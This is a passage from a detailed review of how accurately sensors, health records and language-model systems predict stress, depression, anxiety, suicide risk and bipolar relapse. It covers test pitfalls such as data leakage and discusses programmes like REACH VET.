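Another way to test a detector is to ask the wearer each time it goes off. *Momentary Stressor Logging and Reflective Visualizations* (Neupane, Saha and colleagues, 2024) reports a 100-day study that did this with 122 people in the United States. A smartwatch app monitored the pulse for changes that might indicate stress. After each episode of such changes, the app asked the wearer whether the episode had been stressful. Anyone who answered "stressed", "probably stressed" or "unsure" then had to name the likely cause.

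The app sent 35,981 prompts and received 26,732 ratings. Participants logged 11,222 causes of stress, which implies that they confirmed about 42% of the episodes they rated. This percentage is on the high side because it includes answers of "unsure", which was among the ten most common causes. *How Many Times Do People Usually Experience Different Kinds of Stressors* (2025) analysed data from 68 participants in the same project and counted only clear descriptions of a cause, which participants gave for 9,797 of 24,459 episodes (40%).

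The 42% figure includes responses to prompts sent after episodes that the app scored as unlikely to be stressful, which the researchers included to collect varied data. By their selection rules, about a third of prompts came from the lower three quarters of scores. An app that reacted only to high scores would probably get more confirmations, so 42% is not the positive predictive value of a finished stress alarm. However, participants could see the app's score while they gave their rating, which may have led some to agree with it.

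The study also has no comparison with prompts at random times, so the 42% is hard to interpret. If people would call themselves stressed at 35% of random moments, the odds of stress at an alarm are only 1.3 times the odds at a random moment, but if they would do so at 10%, the ratio is 6.5. Neupane and colleagues therefore recommend a randomised trial against random prompts.

Participants noticed the problem with arousal themselves. One complained that the app reported stress while they were watching television, eating or excited about something. Another, who was writing a dissertation and regarded the stress as part of the work, turned off the notifications and then took off the watch, even though the detector may well have been right.

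Average stress ratings nevertheless fell by about 11% over 14 weeks. However, there was no control group, and people also received weekly charts of what had stressed them, so the alarms may have contributed little to the decline. Still, asking the user a question is a fairly harmless response to a doubtful detection, because the user can correct it. Using such detections to time an intervention is more demanding, and a stress detector has already failed at this in a smoking trial.

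### What happens on new people and in new years

Depression changes more slowly than stress, so a model can use weeks of data on sleep, movement and phone use. The standard test of whether such models transfer is still GLOBEM, a collection of data from students at one US university. In *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recorded phone and Fitbit data from 497 students for ten weeks each year from 2018 to 2021, and some students took part in several years. The task was to tell from the previous four weeks of data whether a student's questionnaire showed at least mild symptoms of depression, as 40% to 47% of questionnaires did.

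The researchers tested 18 algorithms, and the table shows the balanced accuracy of the best three. Giving everyone the same answer would score 0.5.

| Algorithm | Same people, later weeks of the same year | A year left out of training | Across the start of the pandemic | Same people, a different year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that combine behaviour with its context | 0.691 | 0.502 | 0.519 | 0.494 |
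| Separate models for each sensor, then combined | 0.649 | 0.536 | 0.528 | 0.545 |
| Reorder, a neural network designed to transfer | 0.626 | 0.547 | 0.525 | 0.573 |

The algorithm that scored best within a year did not make useful predictions in a new year. Reorder transferred best, but its balanced accuracy was still very poor, at 0.547. Algorithms did only slightly better when tested on the same students in a different year, with a best score of 0.573.

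Xu and colleagues also measured how much the datasets differed, which helps to explain the failure. Daily steps fell by nearly half after the lockdown of March 2020, and a simple model trained on data from 100 users could identify which year a day's data came from with 91% accuracy. By contrast, even the features most strongly related to depression, such as short sleep and unlocking the phone at night, had correlations with it only slightly above 0.1. A model trained on such data can easily learn to predict depression from habits specific to one year.

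The season may also matter. In the Dutch study, the link between how stressed participants felt and the watch's score was weaker in the two groups that took part in summer, and it averaged zero in one of them. The researchers could only guess at the reason.

Anxiety detectors also become less accurate when the situation changes. Sahu, Gupta and Lone (2025), in *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?*, measured heart activity and skin conductance in 111 students in India while they gave a speech, joined a group discussion and had an interview. The best AUC was 0.82 when a model was trained and tested on the same activity. When a model was trained on one activity and tested on another, the best AUC for each pairing was between 0.57 and 0.65, even though the students were the same. This is a serious weakness for a just-in-time tool, because nobody knows in advance what its users will be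 anxious about.

The researchers then took models trained on the Indian students and tested them on two public datasets from other regions. The best AUCs were 0.73 to 0.74 on a dataset of 15 people, where "anxious" meant doing a stressful speaking and arithmetic task and "not anxious" meant reading magazines. On the other dataset, where the labels came from people's own ratings of distress during a speech, the best AUCs were only 0.62 to 0.67. There may be other reasons for the gap, but like the Garmin results, it suggests that bodily signals separate a hard task from a quiet one better than they separate people who feel anxious from people who don't.

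Accuracy was also misleading for one of the models that Sahu and colleagues tested. It was 71% accurate, with an AUC of 0.59, but detected only 8 of 196 anxious samples (4%).

### Whether language models do better

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly given sensor data to large language models, hoping that the models' general knowledge about people can make up for scarce training data. In one such system, PULSE, a language model examines a person's phone data step by step. It can retrieve a summary of the day, compare the day with what is normal for that person, and look up similar past cases along with what people reported at the time. Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026) tested PULSE on existing records from 50 cancer survivors, with 4,112 survey entries.

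The model predicted positive mood, negative mood, whether the person wanted to change how they felt, and whether they were available for support. The last two are close to the vulnerability and receptivity that a just-in-time tool needs to estimate. The model's balanced accuracy averaged 0.725 when its input included the short diary text the person had just written, and 0.637 when it did not. A version that gave the language model a fixed summary of the data and took a single answer scored 0.601 with the diary text and 0.515 without it, so the ability to investigate the data helped considerably.

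Without the diary, balanced accuracy fell from 0.716 to 0.591 for negative mood, but only from 0.722 to 0.713 for availability. This makes sense because movement and phone use reveal whether someone is busy more readily than whether they are sad. It suggests using sensors to choose a convenient moment and asking the person how they feel.

Even with the diary, the predictions of negative mood were far from reliable. The false-positive rate was 16.9%, and negative mood was present in about 32% of entries. Together with the balanced accuracy, these figures imply that the model detected negative mood in about 60% of these entries and that about 63% of its positive predictions were correct. It also overestimated negative mood, predicting an average score of about 6.2 when the real average was about 3.2.

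PULSE was more accurate when its confidence was higher. In the 348 cases where it reported a confidence of 0.85 or higher, its balanced accuracy for the wish to change one's feelings was 92%. Those cases were only 8% of the total, but a tool could intervene in them and do nothing in the rest.

Wang and colleagues tested the system without a diary by hiding diary text that people had written, so they tested it only at moments when the person had answered a survey. A real tool would need its sensors most when people don't answer, and people who are too upset to answer may also use or carry their phones differently. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and call for a test at those moments.

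The test of OAK-Mind is stricter because the system uses no labelled examples from other people. Several language-model agents each examine one kind of behaviour (sleep, activity, travel or phone use), and other agents combine their findings and fill in a questionnaire on the person's behalf. The system then classifies the person's symptoms as improved, unchanged or worse over a period of at least 50 days. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 124 people from GLOBEM and 40 from another student study.

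| Accuracy | Depression, 124 people | Depression, 40 people | Anxiety, 124 people | Anxiety, 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAK-Mind | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Best conventional model | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Always answering "stable" | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

In the larger group, OAK-Mind correctly classified roughly 13 more people for depression and 4 more for anxiety than giving everyone the same answer would have. In the group of 40, it beat the best conventional model by less than two people for depression and less than one for anxiety, differences that could easily be due to chance.

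Some of OAK-Mind's gain may come from the person's earlier questionnaire score, which the model receives along with the sensor data. That score helps predict change because a person who starts at zero can't improve and a person who starts near the top can hardly get worse. Testing a version with the earlier score and no sensor data would show how much the score contributes, but Ji and colleagues don't describe this comparison. The ground truth is also unreliable, because each scale runs only from 0 to 6 and a one-point change counts as improvement or worsening.

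Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026) reported that language models had predicted depressed mood in teenagers within days from data on their phones. Isaac Treves, who led the study, stressed how quickly AI can analyse text entries. If the predictions relied mostly on text, the result would agree with PULSE, where the person's own words helped most in predicting mood. Treves's team is now developing an app that turns the predictions into interventions. Its safety will depend on how often it raises false alarms or misses cases among teenagers outside the study, many of whom may write much less on their phones.

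### How a test can overstate accuracy

Many published scores are higher than these, partly because of how researchers test their models. One cause is data leakage, where information that wouldn't be available in real use gets into a model's training or testing.

Accuracy is most often inflated by putting the same person's data in both the training and test sets. Suppose 20 of 100 people are depressed nearly all the time and the other 80 almost never. A model that learns to recognise each person can predict that person's usual state and score very well without detecting any signs of depression. It will then fail on a new person. Even a simple model in the GLOBEM study, given 50 days of data from each participant in each year, identified the right participant out of 705 in 46% of cases, compared with 0.14% for guessing.

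The AUC of 0.82 for anxiety may be inflated by overlap between the training and test data. Sahu and colleagues cut each student's recording into short windows, and they say this test used the same participants. Each student rated their anxiety once per activity, so the windows from one student presumably share a label. If some of those windows were in the training data, the model could label the others correctly just by recognising the student.

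Training a model on people's earlier data and testing it on later weeks from the same people is appropriate if the tool will collect a month of data from each user before it does anything. It is a mistake to present the result as the accuracy for someone who has just installed the app.

Data from later in a study can also leak into earlier predictions. Researchers commonly compare each day with the person's median, and if that median covers the whole study, a prediction for week two uses data from week ten. Overlapping windows can also cause leakage. In GLOBEM, each weekly questionnaire is paired with the previous four weeks of data, so neighbouring examples share three quarters of their data, and a random split would put nearly identical examples in the training and test sets. Xu and colleagues avoided most of this overlap by training on the earlier 80% of each person's data and testing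 on the rest. The risk is greatest when actual ratings are sparse, as in bipolar studies, because researchers are then tempted to apply each rating to many days.

Having many features and few patients can make a model look more accurate than it is. If a researcher tests 1,000 features from 30 patients and none is related to relapse, about 50 will still appear related by chance at the usual 5% significance level. If the researcher selects those 50 using all the patients and only then splits the patients into training and test groups, the model will seem to predict relapse in the test group, because that group's data was used to select the features. The researcher can avoid this by selecting the features again within each training group.

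Numbers like these are realistic. One of the conventional models in the OAK-Mind comparison had 325 inputs and 93 training examples. The inputs were the earlier questionnaire score and six statistics for each of 27 features in two periods. On depression, the model scored 0.38, which is worse than always answering "stable". The comparison exposed this failure because it tested the model on people who were not in its training data.

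Choosing the best of many models on the test data has a similar effect. Sahu and colleagues tried 155 combinations of algorithm and features for each pairing of activities, and the range of 0.57 to 0.65 comes from the best combination for each pairing. When they averaged the results for each set of features over all the pairings, the highest AUC was 0.59, and no set identified half of the anxious samples.

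A model that passes a sound test within one study may still fail elsewhere. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud et al., 2024, *Science*) examined models that predict how patients with schizophrenia respond to antipsychotic drugs. Models that were accurate within the trial they were developed on did no better than chance in other trials. Training on several trials combined didn't improve predictions for a new one. These models used clinical data, so the problem isn't specific to phone sensors or wearables.

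### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

An average score can also hide a group for which the model works badly. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80% in a sample that is 90% women, and cases are equally common in both sexes. It could detect 84% of cases among women and only 44% among men.

Most studies in this field include too few people from some groups to show how well the models work for them. In the PULSE evaluation, 90% of participants were women and 94% were White, which leaves about five men and three people of other races. Xu and colleagues deliberately recruited more students from minority groups, but only 3.3% of their participants were Black. With so few people, estimates for a subgroup are very imprecise. If a model detects 7 of 10 cases in a group, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

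Direct evidence on whether errors are more common in some groups than in others is mixed. Siepe and colleagues found no sign that the link between the watch's stress score and felt stress depended on age, gender or depression, but this is only mildly reassuring because there was hardly any link. They also cite a 2025 study in which sensors and self-reports disagreed more among people with more depressive symptoms. In the laboratory, Rosenbach and colleagues found that bodily responses to mental stress varied with sex and with a person's usual heart rate variability, so a single threshold could produce more false alarms in some groups than in others.

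Models also tend to perform worse on more varied samples. Ji and colleagues cite research in which GPS data predicted depression much less well in a large, mixed sample than in a smaller group of students. Sahu and colleagues describe a study of 678 people in eight countries in which models of mood did poorly both within and across countries. Because so much of this research uses students, an app sold to the general public will probably do worse than the published figures.

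### Models fitted to one person

Giving each person their own model can account for these differences, but one person provides little data, especially about rare events. For the Dutch students whose stress score fell when they felt stressed, a shared model would get the direction of this relationship wrong, while a personal model could learn it correctly. But a standard classifier trained only on one patient's data can't learn to predict relapse into drinking before that patient has had a drink, and by the time it has data on enough relapses, its warnings come too late.

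Pulick, Curtin and Mintz (2025), in *Idiographic Lapse Prediction With State Space Modeling*, propose a way around this. They used data from 148 people in Wisconsin who had stopped drinking one to eight weeks earlier. Researchers followed the participants for up to three months. Each morning, participants answered nine questions on topics including their mood, their urge to drink and the risky situations they expected. Any drinking counted as a lapse.

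A state space model assumes that these answers are noisy signs of a hidden state that changes from day to day. In its simplest form it has two equations:

State tomorrow = A × state today + random change

Today's answers and drinking = C × state today + measurement noise

The first describes how the person's condition develops, and the second how it shows in what they report. Fitting the model means estimating A and C for each person. The estimates use every morning's answers, including those from days without a lapse, so the model can learn how someone's urges and moods develop before any lapse occurs. It can also skip missing days without filling them in, and predict one day or seven days ahead without separate training.

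The researchers compared these personal models with two standard kinds of classifier at predicting a lapse on the same day, within three days and within seven days. Each prediction used only information available by that morning. With 30 days or more of a person's data, the probability that the personal models had the best average AUC was typically above 99% for all three periods. With 15 days, it was 73% for the same day and below 0.1% for the two longer periods, where the standard classifiers did better.

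These percentages show how sure the researchers can be that one method is better, but even a nearly certain improvement can be small. The comparison uses the AUC, which does not measure calibration.

The larger practical problem is how to make predictions during the first month. A person who has just stopped drinking needs help from the first day, and many people abandon an app within weeks. Pulick and colleagues' results suggest starting with a model trained on other people and switching to the personal model after about 30 days, although the starting model has all the transfer problems described above.

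The method also depends on people answering questions. Pulick and colleagues chose one survey a day because they considered four unrealistic outside a study, but even one is a burden that passive sensing was supposed to remove. Participants could earn up to about $800, depending on how much they completed. The researchers excluded from the analysis three people who answered fewer than a quarter of the morning surveys, and a real service would have to decide what to do for such users.

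A model tailored to one person can also detect mental states poorly. In Epstein and colleagues' study of opioid patients, the model still missed more than half of heroin cravings after 16 weeks of tailoring to each patient. People also change, so a model trained on someone's habits while they were employed may become inaccurate after they lose the job, just when they may need help. Because every user has a different model, developers can test the procedure that produces the models, but they can't test each one before somebody relies on it.

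## How accurately suicide and self-harm can be predicted

Most models that predict suicide use health records instead of sensors. They use diagnoses, prescriptions, hospital visits and earlier attempts to estimate a patient's risk over the next month, year or longer. Suicide is rare even among psychiatric patients, so these models raise many false alarms for every correct one. Researchers disagree about whether the false alarms make the models useless.

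### What 53 studies found

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%. The positive predictive value ranged from 6% to 17% at the base rates in the cohort studies, which were 0.7% for suicide, 2.1% for self-harm and 1.6% for either.

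| Outcome and study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |

The sensitivity of 82% comes only from case-control studies, in which researchers pick people who have already harmed themselves and compare them with people who haven't. In cohort studies, where researchers take a whole group of patients and count who comes to harm, the models missed more than half of the cases for every outcome.

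Suppose 700 of 100,000 patients will die by suicide. A model with the pooled accuracy flags 5,280 patients, of whom 315 die by suicide and 4,965 do not. The other 385 deaths are among patients it didn't flag.

Spittal and colleagues also projected how often alarms would be correct in other populations. They assumed that an alarm multiplies the odds of harm by 10, above the 6.5 to 9.9 in the pooled results. In the general population, 0.1% of suicide alarms would be correct over a year. Among patients treated in hospital for self-harm, 17% of suicide alarms and 66% of alarms for repeated self-harm would be correct.

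The 66% is probably too optimistic. It covers a whole year, while clinicians mostly need to know about the first days and weeks. After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, for example, the risk of self-harm is 6.5% over a year but only 2.1% over four weeks, and at the four-week rate 18% of the same model's alarms would be correct. The projection also assumes that a model can distinguish patients equally well when all of them have already harmed themselves, even though past self-harm, one of the most useful predictors, no longer helps to tell them apart. In one of the pooled cohorts, which consisted of people in Iran who had attempted suicide (Amini et al., 2016), an alarm multiplied the odds of suicide by only 1.8.

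The underlying research is also weak. Spittal and colleagues rated only three of the 53 studies at low risk of bias, and excluded another 48 because they didn't report enough data.

### Why case-control studies exaggerate accuracy

In a case-control study, the researchers decide how common the outcome is. In a Turkish study, Cansel and colleagues (2023) tried to use blood counts to identify people who had attempted suicide. Of the 218 participants, 45% had attempted suicide and the rest were healthy. The positive predictive value was 84%, but it would be 12% if the base rate were 2.1% and the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

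Pooled sensitivity for self-harm was 82% in case-control studies and 46% in cohort studies. A likely explanation is that the controls in case-control studies are often too easy to tell apart from the cases. A model can separate an emergency patient from a healthy volunteer by detecting almost any sign of illness, but in a clinic it has to find the few patients who will harm themselves among many who are just as ill. The base rate can't explain the gap, because sensitivity doesn't depend directly on how common the outcome is.

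### How accurate is accurate enough

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Most people who go on to harm themselves would be classed as low risk, and most of the intensive care would go to people who may not need it. They judge that the models fully meet one of twelve accepted principles for a screening programme and partly meet another.

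However, their standard for a useful alarm is very high. The only scenarios they consider accurate enough to be clinically useful have positive predictive values of about 78% or more, and they don't derive this standard from the benefits and drawbacks of any particular response.

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, calculated how high a patient's risk must be for an intervention to be cost-effective. The thresholds mentioned earlier, 0.8% for follow-up calls and 1.7% for cognitive behavioural therapy, come from this study and refer to the risk of a suicide attempt. For suicide deaths, the thresholds are 0.07% and 0.2%, respectively. They note that medicine accepts similar thresholds elsewhere. For example, US guidelines recommend anticoagulants for patients with an irregular heartbeat (atrial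 fibrillation) once their annual risk of stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%.

These thresholds assume a generous spending limit of $150,000 per year of life in full health gained. At that limit, a model with 95% specificity needs a sensitivity of 17% to make follow-up calls worthwhile. At a limit of $50,000, it needs 57%, which is more than the pooled cohort models achieve.

A larger problem is that Ross and colleagues assumed calls reduce suicide attempts by 17% and therapy reduces them by 53%. Most of the evidence for this comes from people who had sought emergency care, often after an attempt. The researchers had no evidence on patients whom a model had picked out and who hadn't asked for help. If the true effects are half as large, the thresholds for attempts double to 1.6% for calls and 3.4% for therapy. Ross and colleagues therefore recommended pilot studies and considered large-scale use premature.

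Seyedsalehi and Fazel add that a low positive predictive value may be acceptable if being flagged does no harm and the help that follows has other benefits. They also object to dismissing models for a modest AUC. OxSATS, which Fazel helped to develop, uses 11 items to estimate the risk of suicide in the year after self-harm. Its AUC is 0.77, about the same as that of the best models for predicting which hospital patients with COVID-19 would deteriorate.

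Specifying the population resolves much of this dispute. In US primary care, about 0.17% of patients attempt suicide each year. A model with 25% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag patients whose average risk is about 0.9%, just above the threshold for calls. The remaining patients would have an average risk of about 0.14%, well below the threshold. Nobody can phone every primary-care patient, so a model could help choose whom to call.

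About 2% of patients treated in hospital for self-harm die by suicide within a year. Among those whom a typical model didn't flag, the rate would still be about 1.2%, many times the thresholds that Ross and colleagues calculated for suicide deaths. By the reasoning of the models' defenders, all of these patients should therefore be offered help, as Spittal and colleagues recommend. Using a model to withhold help from the "low-risk" group would be a mistake.

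### REACH VET

The US Veterans Health Administration has used a suicide model nationally since 2017, in a programme called REACH VET. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) describe the process in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*. Each month, software scores everyone who has received care in the past two years and flags the highest-scoring 0.1% at each facility. A coordinator passes the names to clinicians, who review each patient's treatment and contact them to offer more support, such as a safety plan for a crisis. In 2021 the programme involved about 6,800 patients a month, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*.

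The Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET model may well predict suicide accurately enough for outreach, provided that outreach works. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction* reports a positive predictive value of 0.05% for suicide, with 98.1% of deaths missed. These results are poor on the usual measures, but a programme that flags one patient in a thousand will miss nearly all deaths. The model catches 1.9% of deaths, 19 times the 0.1% that random selection would catch. In McCarthy and colleagues' data, 0.28% of flagged patients died by suicide within six months, which is four times the annual threshold for follow-up calls.

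Testing whether the programme works is difficult because the software flags people when their risk is unusually high, and many would improve anyway. McCarthy and colleagues therefore ran the same model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed. They compared how much flagged patients changed in that period with how much they changed once the programme was running, then subtracted the same difference for patients just below the cut-off, in case care had changed for everyone.

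The programme did affect care. Patients completed about 0.3 more appointments each over six months, and those without a recent safety plan were about 8 percentage points more likely to get one. By December 2018, staff were trying to contact 86% of flagged patients and reaching 71% of those they tried.

The evidence on suicidal behaviour is less clear. After adjustment for age and sex, flagged patients were 5 percentage points less likely to have a documented suicide attempt. The difference was only 2 points before adjustment, a surprisingly large change given how similar the groups were in age and sex, so the size of the effect is uncertain. There was no detectable effect on deaths.

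Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, looked at deaths again with more patients and a longer follow-up. At six months, the suicide rate was 18% higher than expected from the earlier period. It was 25% higher at 12 months and 8% lower at 24, and all three differences could be due to chance. The 24-month result is compatible with anything from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. Dent and colleagues estimate they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year.

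These results cast doubt on an assumption in the economic case, though they don't show that REACH VET fails to prevent suicide. Ross and colleagues assumed that every attempt was equally likely to be fatal, so in their calculation deaths fall in proportion to attempts. Dent and colleagues note that people who die by suicide tend to be older, more often male and more likely to use lethal methods than people who survive an attempt. Outreach could therefore prevent many attempts but few deaths.

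The Veterans Health Administration introduced a new version of the model in 2025. Government Executive (2025) reports that this followed an investigation by the news organisation The Fuller Project, which found that the old model gave more weight to being a white man than to risk factors that mainly affect women. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), the new version accounts for military sexual trauma and partner violence, and no longer uses race or ethnicity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients with elevated suicide* describes a model with 650 predictors that identifies cases better than the old one. It is still unknown whether outreach to the patients identified saves lives, and better identification will save lives only if it does.

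### Pop-up and passive alerts at Vanderbilt

An alert about suicide risk can help only if clinicians respond to it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of two kinds of alert in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. When a patient checked in, a model estimated their risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the risk was at least 2%, as it was for 596 of 7,732 visits, the system displayed either a pop-up that interrupted the clinician's work or a note in the patient's record that was easy to overlook.

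Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the passive note. They documented an assessment in 22% and 4% of visits, respectively, which means that about half of those who agreed to an assessment after the pop-up never recorded one. In the same clinics a year earlier, the rate of documented assessments for similar patients was 8%, so the passive note does not seem to have increased documented assessments.

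The trial provides almost no evidence about suicidal behaviour. It was too small, it had no group without alerts, and the researchers found no suicide attempts or episodes of suicidal thinking in either group during the following 30 days.

The average predicted risk was about 3.4%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients, but none were recorded. Medical records may omit some attempts, especially if patients went to another hospital. Even so, a difference this large suggests that the model greatly overestimated risk in these clinics. The alerts can't explain the difference, because about half of the expected attempts were in the passive group, where hardly anyone received an assessment.

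### Predicting the next few days

Health records change too slowly to show which day will be dangerous, but repeated surveys might. Czyz, Koo and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting short-term suicidal thoughts in adolescents using machine learning*, texted a short survey every evening for four weeks to 78 adolescents who had just left a psychiatric hospital. A model used their answers to predict whether they would report suicidal thoughts the next day. It had an AUC of 0.86, and when it predicted suicidal thoughts, it was right 74% of the time.

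The model is a short decision tree that a clinician can read. It compares each person's latest answer with their average so far. For example, it predicts suicidal thoughts for someone whose earlier thoughts were brief and whose hopelessness is fairly low, if they feel like a burden to others and have just become much less confident that they can resist attempting suicide.

*The Application of AI to Ecological Momentary Assessment Data in Suicide Research* (Melia, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies with 4,398 participants. Most of the studies predicted suicidal thoughts. The review gives positive predictive values of 72% to 77%, which appear far higher than any from health records. But it also includes a study of self-harm by Marti-Puig and colleagues (2022) in which the value was only 14.5%, although the two models are otherwise very similar.

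| | Suicidal thoughts (Czyz and colleagues) | Self-harm (Marti-Puig and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity | 81% | 65% |
| Specificity | 82% | 86% |
| Increase in the odds after an alarm | 4.5 times | 4.5 times |
| Base rate | 39% | About 4% (implied by the other figures) |
| Positive predictive value | 74% | 14.5% |

An alarm was equally strong evidence in both studies, but the adolescents reported suicidal thoughts in 39% of their surveys, while self-harm was about a tenth as common. This difference in frequency is the main reason suicidal thoughts are easier to predict than acts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, even found a higher pooled AUC for attempts (0.84) than for thoughts (0.77). They call the results promising, but the AUC does not account for the base rate, and only 5 of their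 42 studies tested a model on outside data.

Suicidal thoughts also tend to persist from one day to the next. The best predictor in Czyz and colleagues' model was how long earlier thoughts had lasted, and without it the AUC fell to 0.78. An attempt may depend on a sudden argument or on whether the means are at hand, which a survey the evening before can't capture. Most adolescents who think about suicide never attempt it, so a model that predicted suicidal thoughts perfectly would still predict attempts poorly.

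Some evidence suggests that surveys can help predict attempts. Melia and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Wang and colleagues (not the PULSE team), who surveyed psychiatric inpatients several times a day and predicted attempts after discharge. Information collected at the start gave an AUC of 0.71, and adding data on rapid changes in suicidal thinking raised it to 0.89. Adding the share of surveys that patients missed raised it to 0.93, so missed surveys may themselves be a warning sign.

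Sensor data have been much less useful than surveys. Among young adults recruited in an emergency department, a model based on surveys had an AUC of 0.84 and one based on sensor data had an AUC of 0.56. In a study of first-year doctors, adding sensor data to daily mood ratings made predictions of suicidal thoughts slightly worse. A tool that acts on short-term risk would therefore have to keep surveying people, and the adolescents skipped about a quarter of their surveys even though they received $4 for each one.

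### What guidelines advise and what could change them

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Psychiatrists both advise against using risk categories to decide who gets care after self-harm. The English guideline recommends that a mental-health professional assess every patient's needs and circumstances instead. Spittal and colleagues see no reason to change this advice, since machine-learning models are about as accurate as the old questionnaires. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* notes that risk assessments remain common despite this advice, and that English clinicians must still write a "risk formulation" using much the same information.

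American advice is more mixed. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends asking all patients over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts. For primary care, Spittal and colleagues say that the US Preventive Services Task Force doesn't recommend screening, while Walsh and colleagues say it does. Both cite the same 2014 statement, in which the Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening.

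A higher AUC shouldn't be enough to change the guidelines. Seyedsalehi and Fazel want trials that randomly assign whole clinics to use a model or not, and measure what happens to patients. To justify allocating care by risk after self-harm, a trial would have to show that using a model works better than assessing everyone, which the guidelines already recommend. It would also have to count self-harm among patients the model didn't flag, in case a low score leads staff to do less for them. In primary care, where assessing everyone isn't realistic, a model would only have to do better than usual care.

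Few trials could be large enough to detect an effect on suicide deaths, so most would have to measure suicide attempts or hospital-treated self-harm. A reduction in either would be a good reason to offer the programme being tested but, given the results of REACH VET, would not be a good reason to assume that it prevents deaths.

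## Trials of early warning of relapse

Relapse in bipolar disorder looks easier to predict than suicide. People with the illness have episodes of depression and of mania (or hypomania, its milder form), with stable periods in between. The Mental Elf's *Can a circadian rhythm app stop depression and bipolar relapse?* cites research in which about 60% of patients had another episode within two years of their first, and about 75% within five.

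An approaching bipolar episode changes how people sleep, move and talk, which a phone or watch can record to some extent. According to *Aims and structure of the German Research Consortium BipoLife*, episodes usually develop over several days to weeks, so a clinic with early warning would have time to call the patient or adjust the medication. Patients can't always alert the clinic themselves, because emerging mania impairs their judgement of their own state. The clinic may not notice either, because appointments are far apart while patients are well.

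In *Effective trialing of digital interventions in daily life*, Ebner-Priemer, Deserno and Reichert (November 2026) write that observational studies have reported over 95% accuracy in predicting new episodes, but that every randomised trial that used such data to predict and prevent episodes has failed. The claim about trials is a little too broad, because a Korean trial published in June 2026 reported a large benefit from an app that forecasts mood. Several of the failed trials also acted mainly on patients' own ratings, so they hardly tested automatic prediction.

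| Trial | Patients | Length | Comparison group | Trigger for action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONARCA I, Denmark | 78 | 6 months | Ordinary phone use | Patients' daily ratings | No overall difference in symptoms |
| MONARCA II, Denmark | 129 | 9 months | Standard treatment | Daily ratings, plus a learning model on some phones | No difference in symptoms |
| RADMIS, Denmark (two trials) | 400 planned | 6 months | Standard treatment | Daily ratings and phone-sensor data | No effect on symptoms in bipolar disorder |
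| SmartBipolar, Denmark | 201 | 6 months | The same app without clinicians' feedback, or mood ratings only | Clinicians' review of daily data | No difference in mood instability |
| LiveWell, United States | 205 | 16 weeks of app use | Psychiatric care without the app | Daily check-ins | No overall difference in relapse |
| BipoLife A3, Germany | 120 planned | 18 months | The same monitoring, with no warnings to psychiatrists | Automatic alarm from phone sensors | Completed, apparently unpublished |
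| CRM, South Korea | 93 | 12 months | Sham app | Automatic forecast and alerts, plus daily advice | 15 episodes, against 53 with the sham |

### Trials that relied mostly on patients' ratings

In MONARCA I, patients rated their mood, stress and sleep on a phone once a day. A nurse read the entries daily and contacted anyone who seemed to be getting worse. Neither depressive nor manic symptoms differed overall between the groups. *Associations between the cortisol awakening response and patient-evaluated stress and mood instability* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frøkjær and colleagues, 2021) reports that patients entered their mood on 94.5% of days, so lack of use can't explain the absence of an overall difference. Sub-analyses suggested that monitored patients had more sustained depressive symptoms and fewer manic ones.

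The result casts some doubt on an assumption behind all these systems, that a clinic can intervene effectively if it learns of trouble early. It doesn't show whether algorithms can predict relapse, because no model triggered the nurse's calls.

MONARCA II, described in *Daily electronic monitoring of subjective and objective measures of illness activity* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Vinberg and colleagues, 2014), came closer to testing prediction. The nurse reacted if, for example, a patient's sleep changed by an hour or more for over three days. After two to four weeks, the nurse and the patient adjusted the thresholds together. On phones that could collect sensor data, which the researchers expected about half of the patients to use, a learning model combined the ratings with data on calls, movement and location. It could then send a message telling the patient to contact the nurse.

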